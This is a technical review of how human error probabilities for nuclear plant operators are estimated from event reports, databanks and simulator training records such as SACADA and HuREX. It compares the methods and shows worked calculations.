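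In 2020, a search for human error data could still start with the literature. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), looked for data on errors at computer screens because applicants for new reactors were still relying on methods older than computer interfaces. The team went through the proceedings of a specialist conference since 2010 and found very little relevant work from outside the nuclear industry except on aircraft cockpits.

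### The IAEA's common record

Between 1995 and 1998 the IAEA brought together researchers from 13 countries, including two from Birmingham, to design a record that every country could use. It has 14 fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plant identification | Type, name and design of the plant |
| Plant status | For example full power, refueling or start-up |
| Event description | The error in one sentence, then the sequence, the people involved and the hours into the shift |
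| Equipment and controls | What the person operated or affected |
| Location | For example the control room or a switchgear building |
| Root cause analysis | Direct causes, root causes and barriers that failed |
| Data collection method | Field data, simulator, a model such as THERP, or expert judgment |
| Performance influencing factors | For example time pressure or inadequate procedures |
| External error mode | The visible form of the error, such as an omission |
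| Psychological error mechanism | For example a memory failure or a misdiagnosis |
| Interaction type | Whether the error came before an accident, started it, or happened during the response |
| Reference source | Where the information came from |
| HEP and bounds | Only where a country can supply them |
| Error reduction | Specific remedies, such as rewriting a particular step in a procedure |

The field for the collection method serves as a quality grade because it lets users separate observations from calculated values. They need this distinction because the IAEA expected countries to use the data to validate methods of human reliability analysis, and a human error probability calculated with THERP cannot be used to test THERP.

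The researchers disagreed about whether to store HEPs at all. Some thought a derived number for a complicated event was of little use if nobody could trace its origin, and the IAEA left the choice to each country. The pooled database did not appear during the program, and the IAEA concluded that countries could not yet transfer their data. It hoped a common format would make pooling possible later, and recommended the format even to countries that did not share their data.

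### Starting again from the literature

The NRC's current collection is IDHEAS-DATA, which its staff compiled through a large literature review. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra in the NRC's 2021 series, arranges the findings in 27 tables. Three give base HEPs for unfamiliar scenarios, poor information and complex tasks. Another 17 give weights for other factors, from noise and cold to interruptions and mental fatigue. The rest cover the lowest HEPs found, the joint effect of several factors, the time tasks take, dependence between actions, recovery from errors, and the main drivers of failures. The data come from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, and most went into a method that NRC analysts use to estimate HEPs. Using such varied sources partly solves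 the shortage of data, but it brings back Swain and Guttmann's problem of deciding how much a result from one kind of work applies to another.

### Why the banks stayed thin

Cost is the most obvious explanation, but the histories support it only indirectly. NUCLARR had software, permanent staff and a review panel and still reached only 1,212 records, so storing numbers was not the obstacle. Producing observations is expensive, as the arithmetic on simulator hours showed, and Swain complained that researchers had put far more effort into models than into usable data. Moura (2014), in *Human error analysis*, also cites the time needed to fit human performance data into a risk assessment as one reason why collections such as CORE-DATA see little use.

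Confidentiality is a better documented explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. The IAEA listed it first among the reasons why countries could not supply their data, and the common record let contributors remove anything that identified a plant. The IAEA also quoted J. C. Williams, the creator of HEART, as suggesting that many organizations already had partial databases of their own. But Kirwan and colleagues had access to BNFL's incident records, with the influencing factors already noted, and their database was still small. The AIR Data Store and NUCLARR did not depend on foreign governments for their contents either.

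The best-supported explanation is that the databanks used incompatible classifications. The AIR store sorted its numbers by design feature, NUCLARR by equipment and action, and the British work by influencing factor and psychological mechanism, so a record from one bank has no obvious place in another. The IAEA's common record did not solve this because it had each country choose from 11 existing schemes for classifying influencing factors, nine for external error modes and eight for psychological mechanisms. Two countries could therefore fill in all 14 fields and still produce records that did not match.

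Moura makes the same point about industries, which develop schemes from their own work that are hard to apply elsewhere. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, also blame the mismatch between the formats of the data and those of the methods, as well as a shortage of data. They propose a classification with three levels of detail, so that a vague report can be recorded as a failure to detect something and a precise one as a specific failure, such as misreading a cue.

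Missing context was as damaging, because no one can safely reuse a number without knowing the situation it came from. In CARA, the HEP for noticing a visual change on a display is 0.13, and the HEP for responding to a unique and trusted signal with both sound and light is 0.0004. A record containing only "controller fails to respond to an indication" could describe either task, though their HEPs differ by a factor of more than 300. The IAEA acknowledged that there was no detailed guidance on when data from one situation apply to another, and left the decision to judgment.

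The last explanation is that researchers lost interest in HEPs and turned to influencing factors. Kirwan and colleagues noticed the change in 1990, and it is visible in IDHEAS-DATA, which has 17 tables of weights for these factors and three of base HEPs. The change made the banks harder to fill, because a weight compares two error rates and so needs observations under both good and bad conditions. HEPs were still necessary. CARA, for example, needed a base HEP for every task. New methods also kept changing what a useful record had to contain. During the IAEA program, some participants were developing methods that needed details of plant conditions, which most existing databases described only crudely.

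The IAEA said that data for risk assessments must include the number of opportunities for error, but none of the 14 fields in the common record is for that number.

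## Can error rates be counted from incident reports?

Incident reports can give error rates for frequent, scheduled work such as tests and calibrations, but only if someone works out separately how often staff did the work. Nobody writes a report when a technician correctly reopens a valve after a test, so the reports don't show how many times the job was done (the denominator problem). Ten reports of valves left closed fit a human error probability of 1 in 100 if staff did the job 1,000 times, or 1 in 10,000 if they did it 100,000 times.

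### Errors that never reach the file

Even with an exact denominator, the numerator would be flawed, partly because errors below the reporting threshold go uncounted. In the United States, nuclear plants send the NRC a licensee event report mainly when they have broken their technical specifications, the operating limits in the plant's license. A plant has to report a miscalibrated circuit breaker in a safety system but not one in an off-site substation.

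Staff also correct many mistakes before any limit is broken, sometimes without noticing that they made one, so a rate based on reports underestimates how often the error occurs. The rate may still suit a risk model, which needs the errors that nobody corrected in time. But an analyst who starts from this rate and then lowers it to account for a second person's check may count the same correction twice.

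Finally, someone decides after the event what caused it. *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports* (Voska and O'Brien, 1984) describes a pump that failed a test. The plant recorded the cause as mechanical, but the pump would have worked if the operators had set its valves correctly. Such decisions can undercount human errors, but they can also overcount them, because an analyst who looks hard enough can connect almost any failure to somebody's mistake.

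### The NRC's method for event reports

The NRC had asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Voska and O'Brien worked, to find out whether the NRC's file of about 30,000 event reports could supply HEPs. Researchers at Iowa State University had already divided the total number of operator errors at several plants by the hours of operation, but risk analysts had little use for the resulting hourly rate because it mixed every kind of mistake.

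The Brookhaven method uses three worksheets. On the first, the analyst records what the person did wrong, the equipment involved, whether the task was periodic, and any performance influencing factors. If the event report leaves something out, the analyst makes an assumption and labels it as one.

The analyst works out the denominator on the second worksheet. This means listing every activity that includes the same action, noting how often the plant does each in a year, and multiplying the total by the number of similar pieces of equipment. The analyst counts only actions that would have led to a report if done wrongly, so that the numerator and denominator cover the same work. Calibrations of the substation breaker, for example, are left out of both.

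On the third worksheet, the analyst multiplies the yearly opportunities by the number of similar plants, the years surveyed and the share of time the reactors were running. The analyst then divides the number of errors by the result.

Voska and O'Brien demonstrated the method on two errors from reports covering January 1976 to June 1980. In May 1978 an operator at Quad Cities 2 in Illinois noticed that one of the pumps that spray water onto the core in an emergency was locked out, with its suction valve closed, because someone had not restored the system after a test. At Zion 2, also in Illinois, an operator trying to lower the level in one accumulator, a tank of emergency cooling water, opened the drain valve of another.

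| | Quad Cities 2 | Zion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per plant per year | 25 | 8 |
| Similar plants | 22 | 19 |
| Years surveyed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of time running | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total opportunities | 1,732 | 479 |
| Errors reported | 1 | 1 |
| HEP | 0.00058 | 0.0021 |
| 95% interval (binomial) | 0.000015 to 0.0032 | 0.00005 to 0.012 |

The intervals come from the binomial formula and assume the denominators are right. The upper end of each is more than 200 times the lower end because each interval is based on one error. The text of the Brookhaven study gives 24 plants for the Zion example, but the 479 opportunities are based on the 19 plants listed on the worksheet. With 24 plants, the HEP would be 0.0017.

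The yearly figures matter more. A licensed senior operator who knew Quad Cities used drawings and technical specifications to estimate that the plant had 25 opportunities, and the calculation then applied that number to all 22 plants. Voska and O'Brien themselves warn that test requirements may vary significantly from plant to plant.

The Zion result is close to the 0.003 that Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft gives for picking the wrong one of several identical controls. The Quad Cities result is about a fifth of the draft's 0.003 for leaving out a step. Both intervals include 0.003, but they also include values far below it, so the comparison is a weak test of the handbook. Reported errors should also be rarer than the handbook's errors, because the handbook includes errors that people correct.

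Voska and O'Brien met the handbook's authors to ask whether event reports could supply or check the values in its tables. Voska and O'Brien concluded that HEPs from reports were too general for the handbook, because some of its HEPs range from 0.0001 to 1 depending on factors such as stress and experience, which plants did not have to report.

### Conditions and agreement between analysts

An accurate HEP depends on many people, and Voska and O'Brien list the necessary conditions under 17 headings. Someone has to know the plant well enough to see that an error has occurred, and be willing to record it. The utility has to recognize the event as reportable and send in the report, even though the NRC may punish the utility. Clerks have to code the report correctly, and an analyst has to understand it. If one error in ten were lost at each of five such steps, only 59% of the errors would be counted,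 and the HEP would be 41% too low.

Voska and O'Brien recommended studying an anonymous reporting system and adding a question to the report form about how often the plant repeats the activity each year. They did not claim to have shown that the method gives correct values, which would require using it on a large scale and comparing the results with later events.

The study tested whether two people would accept the same proportion of reports as usable. To avoid relying on judgment, a report had to identify a human error clearly, the activity had to recur on a fixed schedule, and an outside document had to give its frequency. Two evaluators separately applied these criteria to 325 short descriptions of pump and valve errors and 192 of electrical and electronic errors. One accepted 13% of the pump and valve errors and 18% of the electrical and electronic ones. The other accepted 21% and 25%,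 so the second evaluator accepted about 60% more of the pump and valve errors. The percentages do not show whether the two chose the same reports, and the study did not compare independent estimates of how many opportunities there were for the same error.

Analysts also have to agree on the type of error, because the type determines what to count. Two developers of a planned NRC databank tried to sort 29 of the electrical descriptions and placed 27, but most fitted more than one category. At Brunswick 1, for example, a defective calibration procedure left a trip setting on a power monitor too high. The developers could file this under calibrating instruments, testing nuclear instruments or writing procedures. A plant calibrates instruments far more often than it writes procedures, so the choice could change the HEP greatly.

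Even when people agree on the type, they can disagree about the denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports from ten plants over five years describe four pressure instruments that someone left isolated behind a closed valve. Each plant has eight such instruments. The technical specifications require each one to be calibrated every three months, and a technician closes and reopens the valve each time. That makes 8 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 1,600 opportunities and an HEP of 4/1,600 = 0.0025.

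But suppose the plants' procedures also require a monthly check, for which technicians close and reopen the same valves. This adds 4,800 opportunities, and the HEP falls to 4 in 6,400, or about 0.0006. One analyst could leave out the monthly check because it is a shorter job with a different checklist. Another could include it because the reports mention only a closed valve, which could have followed either job. The 95% interval around the first estimate runs from about 0.0007 to 0.006 and does not include the second estimate. The interval covers only chance variation in the number of errors, not the possibility that the denominator is wrong by a factor of four.

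The specialists who might have used the method were cautious about it. Voska and O'Brien surveyed 20 of them, and 12 replied. Five had moderate confidence in HEPs from event reports, four had low confidence, three had no confidence, and nobody had high confidence. On average, they ranked event reports below simulator experiments and expert judgment for accuracy, but above computer modeling.

### The German estimates

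German researchers later applied the same idea on a larger scale. The German guidelines for risk assessment recommend HEPs from THERP and a simplified version of it, but THERP's developers probably had American plants of the late 1970s in mind. In *Verifikation von Zuverlässigkeitsdaten für Personalhandlungen und Datenverbreiterung im Rahmen der PSA* (2010), Preischl, of the German reactor safety research organization GRS, therefore wanted to check these values against German experience. He also wanted HEPs for work outside the control room, where many of the errors in German incidents occurred and for which THERP has few entries.

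The method starts from the national file of reportable events. For certain tasks, researchers can determine how often staff did them in the past (Preischl and Hellmich, 2013, *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*). Recurring tests are the clearest case, since the test schedule largely fixes how often they were done. GRS supplemented the event reports with expert assessments, technical documents and conversations with plant staff, and recorded working conditions as well as the counts. It then used Bayesian analysis to estimate an HEP for each task from the number of errors and the number of times staff did the task.

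The errors in the samples include shutting down a reactor by accidentally operating a key switch, swapping pressure-sensing lines, and leaving an emergency diesel generator briefly unavailable during a test. GRS distinguished between slips in carrying out an action, actions based on a wrong idea of the task, and omissions. It listed samples with too few opportunities for error in a separate table.

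Preischl numbered 37 samples in the first phase, although he claims more than 100 in the abstract of his report. Preischl and Hellmich (2016) added another 30 estimates in a sequel with the same title as their first paper. *Quantifizierung der Zuverlässigkeit von Personalhandlungen durch Auswertung der aktuellen deutschen Betriebserfahrung* (Preischl and Fassmann, 2013) reports the resulting total of 67 samples with errors. It also includes 18 samples of safety-related work that staff had always done correctly, for a total of 85 HEPs.

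The 18 error-free samples address a weakness in the Brookhaven method. An analyst who starts from event reports looks only at tasks in which somebody has made a mistake, which makes the HEPs too high. Suppose 50 tasks each have a true HEP of 0.001 and 500 opportunities for error. On average they will produce 25 errors, but in only about 20 of the tasks. An error rate calculated from those 20 tasks alone will be about 0.0025, two and a half times the true value.

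For the error-free samples, GRS looked for tasks in which an error could not have gone unnoticed, because it had to be sure that nobody had made an unreported mistake. Seven samples cover full-load tests of emergency diesel generators, six tests of generator protection, four a step in moving to power operation, and one a simulated loss of the grid. All 18 come from one pilot plant. They reduce the bias but cannot remove it from the 67 samples that GRS chose because of an error.

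Preischl and Fassmann say the two phases verified HEPs that the German guidelines recommend and added to the stock of data. A single sample is a weak check, however. If a handbook gives an HEP of 0.003 and staff have done the task 1,000 times, the expected number of errors is three. Even if the handbook is right, staff will make one error or none about a fifth of the time, so a sample with one error is consistent with both 0.003 and 0.001. The German figures are most useful where the handbook has no entry, because even a wide interval from real work is better than a guess.

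### Counting drops in weapons work

A factory that handles items one at a time can provide a better denominator for an error rate than a power plant can. At the Pantex plant in Texas, the US Department of Energy took nuclear weapons apart and recorded how many it processed. *A Human Reliability Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement* (Bott, 1995) describes how analysts at Los Alamos National Laboratory used these records to estimate how often technicians drop things.

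The number of drops came from occurrence reports. Bott considered the reports fairly complete for such events because drops were obviously important for safety and the Department required plants to report them. The denominator was the number of weapons multiplied by the opportunities per weapon, such as the times a technician lifts high explosive by hand. Production records supplied the number of weapons, but the number of lifts was an estimate from interviews with technicians and engineers. That estimate is easier to check than the yearly total for a whole power plant, because an analyst can watch a whole dismantlement, and the Los Alamos team had videotapes.

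Much of the analysis was classified, and Bott did not publish the drop rates. He reported, however, that technicians dropped high explosive much less often than components made of nuclear material. He suggested that they saw a dropped explosive as a threat to their lives and a dropped nuclear component mainly as an administrative nuisance, and that the extra stress of handling explosive made them more careful. If he was right, a single rate for "dropping a component" would be wrong for both materials.

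The records still had gaps. The analysts often searched the reports by title, which could be misleading, and some reports from the years up to 1988 survived only as titles because the plant had accidentally destroyed the rest during microfilming. Old rates can also overstate future risk, since a plant usually changes the design after an accident. Bott adjusted for this only when he knew of a specific change, because such adjustments tend to produce optimistic estimates.

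Production records also covered only part of the work. They gave HEPs for practiced manual actions such as carrying parts, but the analysts generally used THERP for steps in a written procedure. For dropped tools, the analysts started from the rate for nuclear components and tripled it using THERP's adjustment for very low stress, which is not based on a count.

### Which tasks can be counted

Voska and O'Brien found that tests and calibrations were the only power plant tasks whose frequency an analyst could look up in the technical specifications or similar standards. Of 30,000 event reports, about one in ten described a human error, and about a fifth of those met their criteria, which left roughly 600 usable reports. For errors in other tasks, they proposed having experts estimate the number of opportunities for error, so the denominator of the error rate would be a judgment instead of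 a count.

Some errors have no sensible denominator. A person can brush against a switch whenever they walk past it, and no schedule lists those occasions. A mistake in a written procedure may affect every later use of it, so it is unclear whether to count procedures or uses. Voska and O'Brien also found that the reports contained no information on errors of thinking, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Responses to serious accidents pose the opposite problem. Analysts can count the occasions exactly, because nobody overlooks a serious accident, but there are very few of them. If crews had faced a particular emergency five times and succeeded every time, the 95% upper bound on the HEP would be 45%. Reports from routine work alone cannot fill the gap. A technician reopening a valve after a monthly test has time and a familiar procedure, while a crew responding to a loss of cooling water may have neither.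 An analyst who starts from the technician's error rate has to multiply it by a stress factor, which in THERP came from judgment.

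## How do training simulators yield error probabilities?

Training simulators yield error probabilities because many crews face the same simulated emergency, so an observer can count both attempts and failures. A full-scope simulator replicates a plant's control room and runs on a model of the plant. Licensed crews train on it throughout the year. Instructors can simulate a stopped pump or a broken pipe, so crews regularly practise responses they may never need in the plant.

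In the 1980s, American researchers used simulators to estimate error probabilities in the Operator Reliability Experiments. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that those experiments led to a method for estimating the chance that a crew fails to start its response in time. The data were used only for that method. Two later programmes, SACADA in the United States and HuREX in Korea, describe what crews do in general terms so that analysts can use the records with different methods.

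### SACADA: a rating for each task

The NRC turned to training records after an earlier project, HERA, proved too slow. Chang and Franklin describe how HERA's specialists reconstructed real events from official reports, at about one a month. The collection held about 20 events when the NRC stopped the work in 2011. It described operators' behavior in detail but, like other event reports, did not include the number of opportunities for error, which is needed to calculate a probability.

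That year the NRC agreed with the company that runs the South Texas Project, an American plant, to collect data from operator training, according to *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* (2014). The plant's training department would not spend staff time on the work unless it got something back, so the developers built software that helps instructors write scenarios, review each crew's performance and report to managers. The plant has used it since 2012. Operators normally go through five or six training cycles a year, and plant staff enter the data themselves, so the database can grow for as long as the plant trains operators.

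Each data point in SACADA is one crew's attempt at one training objective element, which is something the crew has to do in response to a malfunction. A scenario contains a few malfunctions, each with several elements. For a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the steam system, Kim and colleagues list 14 elements, from reporting the alarm to stopping the emergency injection of water. Instructors decide whether an element covers a single instruction or several steps of a procedure, and they may divide the same malfunction differently in two scenarios.

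Before the crews run a scenario, an instructor records the context of each element, including its cognitive type and the level of each performance influencing factor. The types in SACADA are detecting, understanding, deciding, acting, and communicating with people outside the control room. The developers added the last type for training. One factor, workload, has three levels. At the worst level, everyone has a separate task and nobody is free to check anyone else's work. The context stays the same for every crew.

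After the run, the crew's performance on each element gets one of four ratings: excellent, satisfactory, satisfactory with deficiencies, or unsatisfactory. Analysts count only the last as a failure. One data set the NRC gave its contractors has 25,784 data points, of which 187 are unsatisfactory and 256 are satisfactory with deficiencies. The failure rate is 0.7%, but it would be 1.7% if both ratings counted as failures.

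A crew can be rated unsatisfactory for performance that would not count as a failure in a risk model. *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) describes a crew that took too long to switch to the procedure for inadequate core cooling. The supervisor noticed late, but the crew then entered the right procedure, and the delay did not affect control of the plant. The crew was still rated unsatisfactory. In another exercise, an operator had to stop every pump drawing from the storage tank before the water fell below a set level. The operator assumed that the level would stop falling once the low-pressure pumps switched to the sump, and nobody corrected the mistake. Both cases add one to the numerator of the error rate, although only the second left a required action undone. If nothing else differs between the simulator and the plant, this makes the rates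 too high for a risk model.

### What each total describes

Published totals for SACADA differ because they come from different extracts. Chang and colleagues used the data available in April 2015. *A framework for using SACADA* (Groth, 2018) reports the totals for July 2017. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database* (Azarm, Kim and colleagues, 2018) and *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities* (Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago, 2018) both use the set of 25,784 data points.

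| Data set | Data points | Unsatisfactory | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACADA, April 2015 | 7,042 | 89 | Chang and colleagues |
| SACADA, July 2017 | 26,153 | 209 | Groth |
| SACADA, set for two contractor teams | 25,784 | 187 | Azarm and colleagues; Nelson and colleagues |
| SACADA, a later NRC analysis | about 18,000 | not stated | Kim and colleagues |
| HuREX, one Korean reactor type | 45,000 rows | not stated | Kim and colleagues |

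Groth warns against treating the overall rates as HEPs, because they mix contexts and because training may include some contexts more or less often than real events do. Instructors also had not recorded a cognitive type for about half of the 25,784 data points. Nelson and colleagues excluded these from their main analysis, leaving 12,791.

In the remaining data, the rate of unsatisfactory performance was 0.58% for detecting, 0.71% for understanding and deciding combined, and 1.36% for acting. Rates differed greatly between contexts. Among the understanding and deciding tasks, one context produced 8 unsatisfactory ratings in 31 trials (26%), and another produced 7 in 1,590 (0.4%).

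### Why analysts pool similar contexts

Each additional factor splits the data into smaller groups. According to Kim and colleagues, the factors in SACADA can combine in 60,000 to 3 million ways, depending on the cognitive type. Nelson and colleagues found data for only 139 contexts for detecting, 222 for understanding and deciding, and 144 for acting. Each context had 20 to 25 trials on average, and even if 24 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the HEP is still about 12%.

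Chang and colleagues show how quickly the sample shrinks as analysts specify the context. They began with 1,990 decisions, of which 1,282 followed a procedure. Crews had trained for the situation in 959 of these, and 861 of the 959 also had clear criteria. Fixing the workload, time, communication and remaining factors left 201 trials, none rated unsatisfactory. They found 115 trials in the same context except that the crew had to rely on its own knowledge instead of a procedure, and one of these was rated unsatisfactory.

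The result is very weak evidence that decisions are riskier without a procedure. The upper bound on the error rate is 1.5% for the 201 trials, and the 95% interval for one failure in 115 trials is 0.02% to 4.7%. Even if the two kinds of decision had the same error rate, a single failure would fall in the smaller group more than a third of the time.

With broader groups, the effects are easier to see. Azarm and colleagues compared the conditions under which crews carried out actions:

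| Actions | Unsatisfactory / trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 8 / 451 | 1.8% |
| Impossible to undo | 16 / 672 | 2.4% |
| Several demands at once | 20 / 778 | 2.6% |
| Non-standard situation | 13 / 274 | 4.7% |
| Controls on a back panel | 4 / 84 | 4.8% |
| All other combinations | 14 / 1,970 | 0.7% |

These rates offer a rough check on THERP's multipliers of two and five for moderately high stress. The error rate is 2.5 times the rate for other actions when there is barely enough time, and 3.6 times when there are several demands at once. Neither ratio isolates a single factor, since 320 of the 451 trials with barely enough time also had several demands.

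A single scenario can also distort the rates. Azarm and colleagues found five unsatisfactory ratings in 16 trials (31%, interval 11% to 59%) of actions that were non-standard, irreversible and done under several demands. Nelson and colleagues list a single scenario with the same count, so the rate probably reflects one hard exercise rather than a general effect of the three conditions.

A similar problem may explain a surprising result for tasks of understanding. Based on psychological research, Chang and colleagues expected errors to rise slowly as conditions got worse and then steeply beyond some point. The crews had one unsatisfactory rating in 377 trials with no adverse factors, two in 362 with one factor, and 12 in 132 with two, but only one in 86 with three and none in 44 with four or five. Chang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little data, poor coding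 of the context, differences in strength between factors, and extra care by operators when a task is obviously hard.

Because exact matches are scarce, most analyses assume that tasks with similar contexts have similar error rates, even if the tasks differ. An analyst can then pool an operator's response to a failed pump with responses to different faults. The result depends on which contexts the analyst accepts as similar.

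### Feed-and-bleed cooling: one event, three answers

Reactor fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, which the steam generators normally remove using feedwater. If all feedwater stops and the crew cannot restore it, the steam generators boil dry. The crew can still cool the core by pumping water into the reactor circuit (feed) and letting hot fluid out through relief valves (bleed). Kim and colleagues compare three estimates, all from SACADA data, of the chance that a crew fails to do this: 0.039, 0.061 and 0.019.

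In all three analyses, the analyst divides the event into critical tasks, describes each task's context in SACADA's terms, and finds an error rate for each task in the database. The event fails if any task fails, so its HEP is one minus the product of the tasks' chances of success.

The estimate of 0.019 comes from James Chang of the NRC, who used three tasks. The shift technical advisor has to notice when a computer display of the plant's safety functions changes color and calls for the procedure on lost cooling. The supervisor has to enter that procedure and make the decisions in it. The reactor operator then has to stop the main coolant pumps and start feed and bleed. The counts allow a reader to rebuild the result:

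| Task | Unsatisfactory / data points | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need for the procedure | 2 / 155 | 1.3% | 0.16% to 4.6% |
| Deciding what to do | 4 / 1,169 | 0.34% | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| Stopping the pumps and starting feed and bleed | 1 / 420 | 0.24% | 0.006% to 1.3% |

The chance that all three succeed is 0.9871 × 0.9966 × 0.9976, or about 0.981, so the human error probability (HEP) is 0.019. The intervals are binomial and assume that the data points are independent. A rough Bayesian combination of the three counts, with very little weight on the prior, gives a range of about 0.007 to 0.05 for the HEP of the whole event.

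The estimate depends on seven unsatisfactory ratings, and most of those may come from other tasks. Chang widened the context of each task to get enough data. For detecting, he accepted readings from meters and indicator lights as well as computer displays, and periods of normal workload as well as busier ones. His one firm rule was never to pool data from a factor's worst level with data from a milder level. Otherwise he decided what to pool using expert judgment and how much the error rates differed.

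Nelson and colleagues took the opposite approach and accepted only data points whose context matched exactly. They used a Bayesian formula:

HEP = (prior HEP × weight of the prior + failures) / (weight of the prior + trials)

They gave the prior a weight of 0.001 trials, so it has practically no influence once there are any data. In their example, a context has one failure in 12 trials, and the formula gives 0.083, which is 1/12. If the 12 trials had produced no failures, the formula would have given less than one in a million, although 12 successes can rule out only HEPs above about 22%. *A Method to use SACADA Data for Estimating Human Error Probabilities* (workshop slides by Fitch, Nelson and Grantom, 2018) points out that the prior does not change when a context has no trials. Most of the possible contexts have none.

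For feed and bleed, the method gave error probabilities of 0.0033 for detecting, 0.053 for deciding, and 0.0011 and 0.0039 for two actions, a total of 0.061. One failure in 19 trials would give 0.053. The March 2018 slides give a total of 0.060 because they leave out the 0.0011 for stopping the main coolant pumps.

Azarm and colleagues counted how many of 31 factors each record shared with the task. They required a match on the factors that seemed to matter most, then added records with fewer and fewer matches as long as a statistical test found no significant difference. For example, the test found no significant difference between one failure in 103 trials at 28 matches and none in 141 trials at 27 matches, so the analysts could pool them as one in 244. But with so few failures, the test can hardly detect a difference. The 141 trials without a failure are compatible with an HEP of up to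 2.1%, more than twice the rate observed at 28 matches.

They also defined the event more broadly, with 11 critical tasks. These included checks that the crew makes in the first procedure after the reactor shuts down, such as whether the turbine has stopped and whether the plant still has electrical power. The values in their table add up to about 0.04, which they report as roughly 0.039. The five tasks from that first procedure contribute about 0.017, and without them the total would be about 0.024, fairly close to Chang's 0.019.

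| | Azarm and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues | Chang, as Kim and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical tasks | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Records accepted | Similar contexts that pass a statistical test | Identical contexts | Similar contexts, by rule and expert judgment |
| Largest contribution | Two actions, 0.015 | Deciding, 0.053 | Detecting, 0.013 |
| HEP for the event | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

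The scope of the event therefore explains much of the gap between 0.039 and 0.019, and the choice of records explains most of the gap between 0.061 and 0.019. Chang's data set was also different, with about 18,000 points.

The totals are within a factor of 3.2 of each other, but the analyses disagree more about the individual errors. Nelson and colleagues put the chance of a wrong or late decision about 15 times higher than Chang does, and the chance of failing to detect the problem about four times lower. A plant trying to reduce its risk would work on decisions if it relied on Nelson's analysis and on monitoring if it relied on Chang's. Kim and colleagues suggest using the three results as a range of uncertainty. That range reflects the analysts' choices but leaves out the uncertainty from the small number of failures, which alone gives Chang's estimate a range of almost a factor of seven.

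A third group of NRC contractors tried to combine SACADA data with research on human thinking and with existing HRA methods (Groth, Smith and Moradi, 2018, *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*). They had the same problem as the older databanks, because they had to fit more than 200 SACADA categories to a different list of influencing factors, and they could produce only a draft of the conversion. Kim and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because it uses a different classification.

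### HuREX: analysts code recordings

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute chose a finer unit of analysis for HuREX and had specialists do the coding. Analysts watch videos of simulator sessions, read the logs of what the plant and the operators did, and record each primitive task, the smallest piece of work that a procedure requires. An instruction to verify that a valve is open contains two primitive tasks. The supervisor asks an operator to check, and the operator reads the indicator and reports back.

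For each primitive task, the analysts record whether the crew succeeded, whether any error was an omission or a wrong action, and what the conditions were. The table for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design with a fully digital control room, has 45,000 rows and 60 columns. HuREX also has data from older control rooms, but the feed-and-bleed example uses only the APR1400 data.

Analysts estimate an HEP with decision trees, in which a few questions about the situation lead to a value, rather than by searching this table directly. The institute's researchers built the trees from the results of a regression, a statistical technique that estimates how each factor changes the error rate when the others stay the same. For gathering information, the only question that mattered was whether the operators had urgent additional tasks. The HEP is 0.00043 without such tasks and about 4.5 times higher,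 or roughly 0.0019, with them, as in the first minutes of an emergency. For carrying out actions, six factors were significant in the regression, including the number of things that had gone wrong and the training of the local operators. No factors were significant for interpreting the situation.

The 0.00043 comes from licensed crews in a modern control room and is less than half of the 0.001 that the 1980 THERP draft gives for misreading a digital readout. But even 45,000 opportunities at this rate would produce only about 19 errors, and many of the rows describe other kinds of task, so both the 0.00043 and the factor of 4.5 must depend on a small number of errors.

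For feed and bleed, the analysts identified four critical steps in three procedures, which contain 20 critical primitive tasks. One step requires someone outside the control room to supply power to the safety valves:

| Primitive task in this step | HEP |
|---|---|
| Moving on to the step | 0.00068 |
| Telling someone to contact the local operator | 0.00068 |
| Communicating with the local operator | 0.0121 |
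| Switching on the power locally | 0.0045 |

The HEPs for all 20 tasks add up to 0.0779, after allowing for errors that operators or their colleagues catch themselves. Kim and colleagues then consider other ways the crew might recover. The success criterion is 40 minutes, and the water in the steam generators reaches the critical level after 20, which leaves the crew about 20 minutes. That is too short for a new shift to arrive, for a full recheck once the plant is stable, or for the shift technical advisor's periodic checks to help. However, a later step in the procedure requires the crew to check that feed and bleed is working. Kim and colleagues give this check an even chance of catching an error, so the HEP is 0.0779 × 0.5 = 0.039.

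The last factor halves the result, and it is not a measurement. The method recognizes seven ways of recovering from an error, and the HuREX data provide values for only one:

| Way of recovering | Chance that recovery fails | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or a colleague notices | 0.5 to 0.9 | HuREX data |
| A step reviews the diagnosis | 0.5 | Rule from an earlier HRA method |
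| A step checks the result | 0.5 | Same rule |
| The shift technical advisor notices | 0.14 to 0.5 | Same rule |
| The crew rechecks everything once the plant is stable | 0.14 | Same rule |
| The next shift notices | 0.05 | Same rule |
| The failure is obvious to everyone | Same as the HEP of the event | Treated as independent of the first error |

The values of 0.5 and 0.14 match the results of THERP's formulas for high and moderate dependence when the HEP is small, which are one half and one seventh. The calculation starts from 45,000 recorded observations but ends with a multiplier much like the ones Swain and Guttmann chose by judgment. Kim and colleagues warn that dividing an event into very small tasks can make the estimate too pessimistic unless the analyst properly accounts for recovery. The method therefore depends most on recovery, although it has the fewest measurements for it.

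The HuREX result is almost identical to Azarm and colleagues' 0.039, but the agreement is a coincidence. The SACADA data come from a Westinghouse plant with conventional controls, where the crew does not need a local operator to supply power. In the Korean example, the three tasks involving the local operator have HEPs that add up to about 0.017 before recovery. The Korean crew also learns of the problem from a different procedure and has relatively little time to spare. Kim and colleagues conclude that the difference between the numbers cannot be used to judge which method is better or which plant is safer.

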